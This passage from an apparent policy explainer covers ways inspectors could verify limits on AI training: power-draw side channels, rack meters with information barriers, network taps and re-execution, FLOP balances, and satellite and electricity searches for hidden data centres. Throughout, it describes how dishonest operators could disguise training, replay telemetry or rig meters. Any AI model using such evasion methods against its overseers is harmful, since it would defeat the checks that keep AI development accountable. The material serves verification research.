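The meter measures only the left side. In the A100 tests, the energy per operation varied from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format, which the owner controls. An owner can therefore run the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

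Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. Their upper bound is 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. It exceeds one because the hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. With the tightest extra checks, including re-execution of the declared work, the bound falls to 0.059. At that bound, a site with 100,000 A100s could still complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

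Training and inference use the same kind of arithmetic, so a chip's total energy use doesn't show which one it was running. Moment-to-moment changes in its power draw reveal more. Each time training updates the parameters, a step that inference doesn't have, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and the current drops briefly.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this difference by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. For three of the disguises, the software caught at least 99% of the samples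 without having been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise trained only a small set of added parameters, in short bursts between stretches of inference, and the software caught it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the drop in current raised this to at least 98%, though they added the rule because of this disguise.

Sensors already in the chip are cheaper. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tried to detect training from nine readings taken once a second, including power, temperature and clock speed. Gargiulo and Kulp put the method's accuracy at 98% on average and 43% when training is disguised in the way that is hardest to detect. But the readings pass through the owner's software, so a dishonest owner could replay old readings instead of disguising the training.

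Inspectors may not be able to foresee every way of disguising training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only the permitted work on an H200, inference and idling, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the recordings used to set the alarm level must not contain any training. When 90 seconds of training were added to the 28 minutes of recordings, the software no longer detected training that ran alongside inference. It also raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem.

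One meter for the whole site would be simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, only 13% of training runs escaped detection, and they needed 93% more computation to achieve the same result.

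These figures come from a model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real one. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and harmless work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The simulated training also took up at least a fifth of the computing load, whereas a banned run on 1,000 chips would take up only 1% of a site with 100,000. Inspectors would probably need a meter on every rack to notice a run that small. To rule out banned training at a busy site, they would also need evidence from network taps or re-execution.

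Inspectors can also estimate power use from heat, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. If 24 litres of cooling water flow through a room every second and leave it 10°C warmer, the room is producing about one megawatt of heat. Comparing this figure with the metered power helps inspectors notice a cable that bypasses their meter. The thermometers, flow meters and thermal cameras are standard industrial equipment, but heat builds up and fades too slowly to show power use rising and falling once per second.

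### Locating chips from a distance

A chip's replies to messages could also show roughly where it is. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply. To make it seem nearer, someone would have to extract its secret key and install it in a device close to the server.

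Timing messages is routine on the internet, but Scher and Thiergart think AI chips would need better protection for their cryptographic keys before governments could rely on it to locate chips. That would require new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. The inspected party might accept these checks more readily than visits because they reveal only a chip's general location. This also means they can show that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to a nearby warehouse.

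### Whose equipment is it?

Neither government can trust the other's equipment without checking it. If the inspected party supplies a power meter, it could build one that always reports idle chips. If the inspecting party supplies it, the meter might contain a hidden transmitter. Harack and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that shows a state is complying can also make it less secure.

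The fear of spying is reasonable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and parameters, so a probe that can recognise training well may also be useful for stealing secrets. Limiting how often the probe takes readings would reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but they found most of the useful signal at low frequencies, and accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256. A site meter needs only two readings a second.

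Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. They want inspectors to be able to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead was made. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this from 1996 to 2002. Britain began a joint project with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, in 2007, and the two countries built a prototype.

Their solution is an information barrier, a closed box that contains the detector and a computer and lets out only a yes or no. In the British-Norwegian version, the detector measured gamma rays from the container, the computer checked them for the signature of weapons-grade plutonium, and the inspectors saw only a green or red light. At a data centre, the box would compare the power readings with the recording of permitted work and show a green light if they matched.

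Engineers from both sides would design the box together, using parts simple enough for each side to check. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who study nuclear verification, took this to an extreme by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Nobody designing it then could have planned a secret weakness to exploit in warhead inspections.

Even with an agreed design, whoever builds the boxes could slip in a few altered ones. Random selection makes this risky for the supplier. The supplier delivers two boxes, and the other side picks one to install and takes the other home to dismantle. If one of them is rigged, the chance of catching it is 50%. The odds can improve with larger batches. If the supplier rigs four boxes out of 20 and the other side dismantles ten, the other side has a 96% chance of finding at least one rigged box. This works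 only if the experts can recognise a rigged part, and if both sides watch or seal the remaining boxes until they are installed. The boxes for dismantling should be unused, because used ones could carry secrets out of the site.

No treaty has yet used such a barrier to verify a warhead, and none exists for AI chips. False alarms would be an immediate problem. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour at that rate. The parties would have to agree on how to combine the results and what inspectors may look at when the light turns red.

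### A kit for one large data centre

The following list is for the imaginary site with 100,000 H100s in 3,125 racks. The quantities are illustrative.

| Item | Number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors carry** | | |
| Serial-number readers with a copy of the register | 20 | on sale |
| Laptops for checking the chips' secret keys | 10 | parts exist |
| Handheld seal readers | 10 | in use at the IAEA |
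| Clamp-on current probes | 50 | tested on single chips |
| **Stays installed** | | |
| Seals on rack doors | 6,250 | in use at the IAEA |
| Cameras | 150 | in use at the IAEA |
| Rack power meters with information barriers | 3,125 | idea; ordinary meters on sale |
| Meters on the main power supply and cooling water | 20 | on sale |
| X-ray scanners and weighbridges at loading bays | 2 of each | in use at borders |
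| **Spares and calibration** | | |
| Seals for a year of repairs | 2,000 | in use at the IAEA |
| Spare cameras | 15 | in use at the IAEA |
| Spare rack meters | 310 | idea |
| Rack meters for dismantling | 300 | idea |
| Electrical loads of known size, to test meters | 5 | on sale |
| Servers under joint seal, to test probes | 2 | on sale |

Inspectors would use the loads and servers to check that the meters and probes still read correctly. They would also have to restart servers, load them with the declared programs and supervise the recording of permitted work on them, so that the recordings included no training.

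If 1% of the rack meters were rigged, dismantling 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But each meter covers 32 chips, so just three rigged meters could hide 96 chips, more than enough to complete a banned training run within a year. Dismantling 300 meters would give only a 22% chance of finding any of those three. Inspectors should also clamp their own probes onto 50 randomly chosen racks each day and compare the readings with those of the installed meters. Within a month, they would have a 77% chance of testing at least one of the three racks with rigged meters, though the test could miss the rigging if staff stopped the hidden work when they saw an inspector approaching.

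## Recording and checking what the chips compute

Meters and probes can show that a chip is busy, and in tests they often show that it is training. They don't show which model the chip ran or how many operations went into each job. The use record, the second half of the compute ledger, has to cover both. The data centre operator writes this record, because nobody else knows what each job was for. The difficulty is checking the record without exposing the operator's secrets.

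### From a declared job to a checked one

Imagine a data centre with 10,000 H100s, whose operator says that all of them run one approved model for paying customers. One morning, a customer asks the model to translate a contract. In most recent designs, the job goes through five steps:

1. The operator declares it. An entry in the operator's list of jobs says which chips ran which model, and which stretch of network traffic holds the question and the translation.
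2. A network tap on the cable copies that traffic, along with everything else that passes. In some designs the chip logs its own work instead.
3. The tap calculates a short code from each stretch of traffic and sends only the code to the inspecting party. This is a cryptographic commitment, like the one for the chip register. The operator keeps the traffic.
4. Some time later, the inspecting party picks a few codes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic.
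5. Trusted machines run the approved model on the same question and compare the result with the recorded translation.

The operator can't predict which jobs the inspecting party will check, so it has to record all of them accurately. As with chips in the register, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of one such design, describes thousands of automatic checks a day. If 10,000 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 0.03% of the traffic is false.

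Such checks show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the operator has declared all of it, because chips can compute for weeks while sending very little data through a tap. Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared work as a separate goal, which requires inspectors to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done.

### Where the method comes from

Re-execution began as a way of checking training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "proof-of-learning" scheme proposed by Jia and colleagues, in which the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used between copies. Anyone with these records can start from one saved copy, repeat the training steps and check whether they produce the next copy.

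In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit turned this into a way to check compliance with a treaty. Inspectors would collect the logs of randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of a permitted training run that accounts for the logs. Most later proposals for checking training from logged evidence build on his. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes such protocols as nascent. A developer might also fabricate records of a training run that never took place, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors would need extra tests to catch this.

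Newer designs try to repeat less of the work. A language model has layers that each pass their results to the next. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer commits to the numbers that pass between blocks of layers, so a checker can recompute one block for a few training steps without running the whole model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests whether sealed records of how training progressed, such as the size of each change to the parameters, can help an auditor decide which stretches to repeat. Both are meant for customers who pay another company to adapt a model, and who usually know what job they ordered. A rival government would first have to find out what the job was.

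Harack and colleagues suggested a different arrangement in 2025, in which data centres would contain simple hardware built only for verification. The parties would also share one data centre that both had checked, where they could analyse the evidence without exposing it. The researchers think this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

### Six layers of evidence

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues sorted possible sources of evidence into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

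| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | signed statements of the code, data and model behind each result | security flaws that may require new chips |
| Network taps | copies of the data passing between chips or servers | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | power use and similar readings, combined with re-execution | unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted machines |
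| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | depends on how many staff are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | contradictions between accounts | accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | other countries can't easily check it |

Chips could eventually provide the most exact record, because every other technical layer relies on inferring the computation from outside. A chip could sign a certificate that it trained a particular model with particular code and data. If the chip were also unable to start with altered software, its owner couldn't simply omit certificates.

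The drawback is that the same chip does the work and produces the evidence of what it did, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to put speed before security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A flaw in the silicon is usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

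Sensors and taps avoid this because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them for security alone. Sensors are better for measuring how much work the chips did, and taps are better for identifying what the work was. A sensor-based check depends on the operator's declarations. Kimpson's software learns what permitted work looks like from the current flowing into a chip, and Kimpson found that the inspectors' recordings must include every declared kind of work. Reading a question and writing the answer load the chip differently, so recordings of one don't cover the other. The current stayed stable over five days when the chip was writing answers, but was less predictable when it was idling. The software flagged 9% of idling on one day and 0.1% on another.

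Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

### MIRI's low-trust system

The most detailed plan for network taps is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper from June. Cankaya assumes that the two parties are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, and that they will never trust the same chip. This caution is reasonable, because researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no parts, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. In Cankaya's system, each side therefore trusts only its own electronics, and the parts that both must accept,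 such as glass fibres, are simple enough to inspect.

Each group of chips sits inside a perimeter, and all its communication with the outside passes through taps. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. A training run may need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster internal cables. The taps have fixed circuits and run no software, which leaves hackers little to attack. They calculate codes from the traffic without interpreting it.

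The inspecting party supplies the taps, so the operator checks what they send. A splitter, essentially two fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything a tap sends. The operator recalculates the codes and checks that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator's equipment then converts the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspecting party's device, which checks that the operator has not altered the codes.

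Re-execution takes place in a sealed room inside the same data centre, whose only network connections are a few monitored fibres. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Each cluster receives the same files, repeats the job and checks that the model is on the approved list. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. If the jobs pass, the verdict may contain only their codes.

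Even the inspecting party's own cluster may contain commercial AI chips that the party doesn't fully trust. A small, simple computer controls these chips and gives them the input but not the recorded output, so a rigged chip can't pass the test by repeating that output instead of doing the calculation.

If the operator can't produce the traffic for a code, it has failed the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the operator may have lied, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ, nothing is released from the room and an investigation begins. The inspecting party could fake malfunctions to get information out of the room, because each withheld verdict can carry one bit. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults are normal.

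Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. These are design requirements, and nobody has yet measured the cost of a complete system.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects that the conflict between transparency and security is self-reinforcing, because limiting what inspectors see leaves some uncertainty, which a treaty's domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. MIRI's system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The inspecting party's machines would handle complete models and customers' messages, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. Each additional room is another place where a leak could happen, but data centres that shared a room would have to send their secrets to it.

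Cryptography might eventually replace the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret data in it. With existing software, one A100 chip takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters, but inspectors would need proofs only for a sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to establish with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests have false entries. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. These proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and most require the operator to reveal the model's structure.

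### Why an approved model is easier to check

Because inference leaves the parameters unchanged, inspectors need only the approved model, the contract and a few settings to repeat the translation. The contract takes up a few kilobytes, and a small cluster can redo the work in seconds. To decide whether the job was permitted, the inspectors only have to compare the model with the copy on the approved list.

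In training, the parameters change at every step, so inspectors also need a saved state to start from. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved state can take more than ten terabytes. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that to check one output, the operator might have to set up the whole data centre for training again and repeat every step from the last saved state up to that output.

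Inspectors may reproduce an arbitrary program's result perfectly and still not know whether the program was training a model, especially if its author tried to hide this. They would have to understand the code as well as run it. Cankaya, replying to a reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until inspectors can also check training.

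This order suits a pause, because most of the permitted work would be inference on existing models. The training runs that the MIRI draft allows with approval are also fairly small. The largest would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s, and inspectors could repeat 1% of it on the same chips in seven hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers hand over all the code for such runs, so inspectors can look for prohibited new methods. Inspectors would see only the code run on monitored chips, so a government could still develop new methods in a secret data centre.

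### When the same calculation gives different results

Re-execution is not straightforward, because AI chips often give different results when they repeat the same computation. They round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and again gets 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

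Real chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers and divide the work among many circuits. The order in which they add the numbers can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' questions the chip is processing together. A tiny difference in the result can lead the model to choose another word. The rest of the translation may then differ too, so an honest operator could fail the check.

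Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the order of the calculations. The operator notes the type of chip, the exact parameters, how the model was divided among the chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. With these details, another machine can reproduce the original order and get an identical result, even if it uses a different type of chip.

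Inspectors could instead accept small differences, raising an alarm only if they calculate that the approved model was very unlikely to produce the recorded answer. This is easier for the operator, but some output that didn't come from the approved model could then pass as rounding error. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained, and that this should be below 0.01% for confidence that re-execution alone would slow training substantially.

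### Bandwidth limits and memory wiping

The parties could also make training difficult without identifying every job, by limiting the speed of the connections between chips. During ordinary training, chips send each other adjustments to the model's parameters. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full set of adjustments is a terabyte. The fast cables in a data centre can carry this in seconds. At ten megabytes per second it would take about 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Answers to customers are mostly text, which needs far less capacity.

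Inspectors could therefore have the operator remove the fastest cables between racks and fit devices that limit the speed of the others. This would not reveal the content of the traffic, but it would interfere with some permitted services, such as generating video. More seriously, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on communication between servers may do little to slow reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is also one of the main ways to improve existing models, so bandwidth limits alone could not enforce the MIRI draft's lower limit for post-training.

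Memory wiping removes anything that undeclared work has left behind in a group of chips. The inspecting party fills the memory with random numbers, then asks the operator to return some of them from unpredictable positions within a strict time limit. If part of the memory holds something else, the operator cannot return some of the numbers from local memory. The time limit is meant to expose an operator who fetches them from another server, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with roughly a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used this difference to tell two servers apart. After the wipe, the operator reloads the approved model.

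Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of chips takes tens of minutes, and that wiping its disks takes hours. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, an attempt to wipe one rack fully took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of disk space unwiped. Wiping a rack without disks might take about 43 minutes. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, inspectors would have to wipe the memory every few minutes to slow training substantially by this method alone.

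### The FLOP balance

Inspectors can draw up a balance for computation much as they do for chips:

operations performed − operations in verified jobs = unexplained operations

If the 10,000 H100s in the imaginary data centre run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose inspectors can match 97% of this to verified jobs. The remaining 3% comes to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is almost enough for one prohibited training run and nine times the limit for post-training an older model.

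The larger the site, the smaller the share that matters:

| H100s running for 90 days | Total FLOP | Share equal to 10^24 | Share equal to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.33% | 0.033% |

The measurement errors have to be smaller than these shares for inspectors to tell a hidden run from an error. Suppose the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are normally distributed, the hidden run has to be at least 3.3 times the standard error of the balance. The standard error can then be no more than about 1% at the site with 10,000 chips, and 0.1% at one with 100,000.

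A remainder of 3% is the difference between 40% utilisation and 38.8%, and inspectors can't currently measure utilisation nearly that precisely. Power readings are too imprecise to tell the two apart. If H100s behaved like the A100s that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested, even the tightest checks could miss 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, enough for more than four prohibited runs.

Re-execution shows how much computation a sample of the declared jobs really needs, which helps with the other side of the balance. Baker and colleagues would also look for declared jobs that take longer than they should, which may mean that the chips were doing something else as well. To spot these, inspectors have to know how fast a well-run data centre could have done the same work, and researchers are still looking for a reliable way to estimate that. Failed and repeated jobs complicate the sum further, because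 if a server crashes and the operator runs a job again, the chips do the work twice to give the customer one answer.

Drawing up a separate balance for each rack every day would reduce some errors. The 10,000 chips fill about 313 racks, so inspectors would have about 28,000 balances after 90 days. If each has a random error of 3%, the errors largely cancel out, and the total is off by only about 0.02%. But if the inspectors' method overestimates the compute used by every declared job by 3%, the error remains 3% however many balances they add up. A dishonest operator would look for such an error, so inspectors should test their method on jobs whose size they already know.

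The accuracy they need also depends on the purpose of the agreement. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers it enough to account for more than 95% of the computation, because the aim is to slow frontier developers. At the imaginary site, the other 5% would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP every 90 days, which exceeds the MIRI draft's limit but is far less than a frontier model needs.

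The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things states can verify today or in the near future. This is plausible for the amount, since inspectors can count chips, but optimistic for allocation if the limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP. Cankaya has only sketched this part of his system, which he calls resource accounting, and he thinks totals alone would not be enough to stop secret AI development. Comparing totals could at most show that work is missing from the record, so he wants evidence that identifies each job.

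### What engineers have built so far

Individual parts work in the laboratory. Cankaya has written a program that exactly reproduces the results of Qwen3 4B, a small public model, though he has not made it fast. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that training is 5% slower with software that always gives identical results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers the tap for customers' inference traffic but not re-execution. Cankaya's system also needs a device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built one around a programmable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would require.

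Two pilot projects now combine several parts of a verification system. Amodo is building a system with network taps and re-execution on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, made up of experts whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

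Earlier attacks on security chips suggest that such tests are necessary. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. In June 2026, Cankaya still wanted critics to attack his design on paper before anyone tried to break it in a laboratory.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reported no known prototype that met any of its three standards: accounting for 95% of computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or leaving less than 0.01% of output unexplained. In a later note, its author was more hopeful about re-execution and about proving what is in a server's memory, and expected prototypes of some of these measures within months.

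### Disclosures by companies

AI companies could start keeping a simpler record of how they use their chips without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they regularly report how they divide their computation between purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development.

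The auditors would check that the computers they can observe follow the reported division, and that the company isn't using others they can't observe. Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that almost every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on these checks.

The argument works well for rules about what happens inside a company. Suppose a developer promises to wait three months before its own staff use a new model. An auditor can't confirm this by watching one data centre, because the developer could run the model in another. The same applies to rules that require companies to get approval for large training runs or to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour.

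The claim holds less well for rules about supply. Governments could slow AI by limiting chip production, which would require a chip register but no record of what the chips do. A rule on training runs also doesn't require auditors to distinguish safety research from other research. The claim is so broad partly because Lifland's definition includes the search for hidden computers, which any limit on computation requires.

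Sorting work by purpose may also be harder than sorting it into training and inference. Re-execution can show that a company trained a certain model on certain data. But the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable, so auditors would need the company's research plans and interviews with its staff to judge its purpose. Customers' work can be ambiguous too. Lifland gives the example of outsiders who use a publicly available model for AI research and then pass the results back to the company.

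Percentages are too coarse for a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. One of Lifland's examples is a rule letting companies use at most 10% of their computation for AI research. For a company with 100,000 H100s, even 1% comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, enough for three prohibited training runs. A foreign government would also want more than assurances from auditors chosen by the company or the company's government.

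The disclosures could still cover research experiments, which a limit on training runs misses. Lifland warns that if governments only delay training, researchers will go on finding better methods. Progress could then come in a sudden burst when training resumes, or rivals could steal the methods first. The MIRI draft restricts research for a similar reason, but relies largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance. Records of how much computation a company uses for experiments would give inspectors physical evidence as well, if the company has shown them all its chips.

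## Searching for undeclared chips and data centres

A government can leave a whole data centre out of the compute ledger, and the remaining entries will still be consistent with each other. Evidence of the omission has to come from outside the ledger, either from the companies that made and sold the chips, from the buildings and electricity the chips need, or from people who know about them.

### Comparing production with declarations

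Few factories make AI chips, so investigators can start from the number produced. For each type of chip, they can extend the chip balance from a single site to the whole world:

chips produced − chips in all registers − chips destroyed or broken − chips in exempt small sets = chips unaccounted for

Suppose a chipmaker has sold 5,000,000 chips of one type, and states declare 4,880,000 of them. The chips are two years old on average, so at the American supercomputing centre's failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 45,000 have broken. Investigators estimate that another 45,000 are in exempt sets, which leaves 30,000 unaccounted for.

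This result is uncertain because nobody certified the destruction of chips before the treaty. If the true failure rate was 0.9% a year, 90,000 chips would have broken, and the shortage of 30,000 would become a surplus of 15,000. Investigators therefore need to trace individual chips as well as check totals. They can use serial numbers to identify the 120,000 chips missing from the registers, and sales records to find the first buyer of each. That buyer can produce the chip or its remains, or name the next owner.

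Investigators can also check the production figure against other records. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so five million H100s need 25 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 26 million, investigators would ask what happened to the other million. Customs records help to follow shipments, because a crate that leaves Taiwan should arrive somewhere else with the same contents and weight. Electricity contracts help to check the number of chips a site declares. Suppose a site declares 50,000 H100s but has contracted for 130 megawatts, enough to run 100,000. The operator may only be planning to expand, but inspectors would want to confirm that the halls meant for the extra chips are empty.

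Researchers already use public information to estimate roughly who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* starts from estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. It then divides those chips among the main owners using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of the largest data centres. The biggest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so investigators could account for much of it by examining a few large firms.

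Smuggled chips are much harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. A treaty would improve the evidence, because China would have to declare these chips and investigators could examine paperwork on both sides of the border. But the wide range shows how little outsiders can learn from sales data once chips have passed through several resellers.

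### What satellites showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what an analyst can learn about large data centres from satellite images. It compares visible-light images, many of them free, with what companies and utilities have published.

The company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The analyst examined eight pictures of the site taken between May 2024 and November 2025. The picture from 14 October 2024 shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, even though each pixel covers ten metres. This fits Khazna's announcement the next day that work had begun.

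A later announcement matches the pictures less well. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but it later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which is more plausible given the pictures.

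The second case was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 AI chips. It was already running, so the analyst looked for equipment instead of signs of construction progress. The pictures show three electrical substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, and the analyst inferred about the same for another of similar size. The utility later reported figures of 142 and 150 megawatts.

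A rougher method, from Epoch AI, estimates a site's power from the number and type of its chillers and cooling towers. For Colossus, it gives 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The estimated range would be enough for about 150,000 to 380,000 chips if all the power went to H100 servers. An estimate this broad can expose a false claim that a huge site is nearly empty, but it can't reveal 1,000 missing chips.

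The pictures from Memphis also helped to expose a breach of the rules. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. A treaty would require a similar count of objects against a written limit, but chips are kept indoors, where aircraft and satellites can't photograph them.

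The locations of both sites were already known. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even a large one can look like any other industrial building. The method is also meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which could power roughly 40,000 to 80,000 H100s. Smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or factories. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. That could still be true, but these limits suggest that investigators would need more than photographs.

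Archived overhead images become more useful once somebody has identified a suspicious building. Analysts can look at images taken before the roof was built and sometimes estimate from the foundations how many rows of racks the building was meant to hold.

### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras on satellites could help show whether a building is in use. A running data centre gives off heat from its roof, chillers and substation. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists recommends research on such images but has not yet tested them on data centres. Bakeries and steelworks also give off heat, so thermal images would shorten a list of suspicious buildings but would not show what is inside them.

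Investigators could use electricity records to find smaller sites. A thousand busy H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, possibly day and night, which is as much as roughly 1,100 average American homes. Investigators could list all customers with large, steady demand and cross off the hospitals, factories and declared data centres. Eighty H100s draw only about 100 kilowatts, which is too ordinary to stand out. A site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records, but it needs fuel, and large turbines are visible from above. The treaty would have to give investigators access to the records, since utilities don't normally share customers' bills with foreign officials.

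### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret site needs people to buy the chips, connect the power, replace broken parts and write the training code. The formula for random checks of chips also gives the chance that at least one of these people reports the site. If each has a 1% chance of doing so within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic, because fear of the same secret police may stop all of them from reporting.

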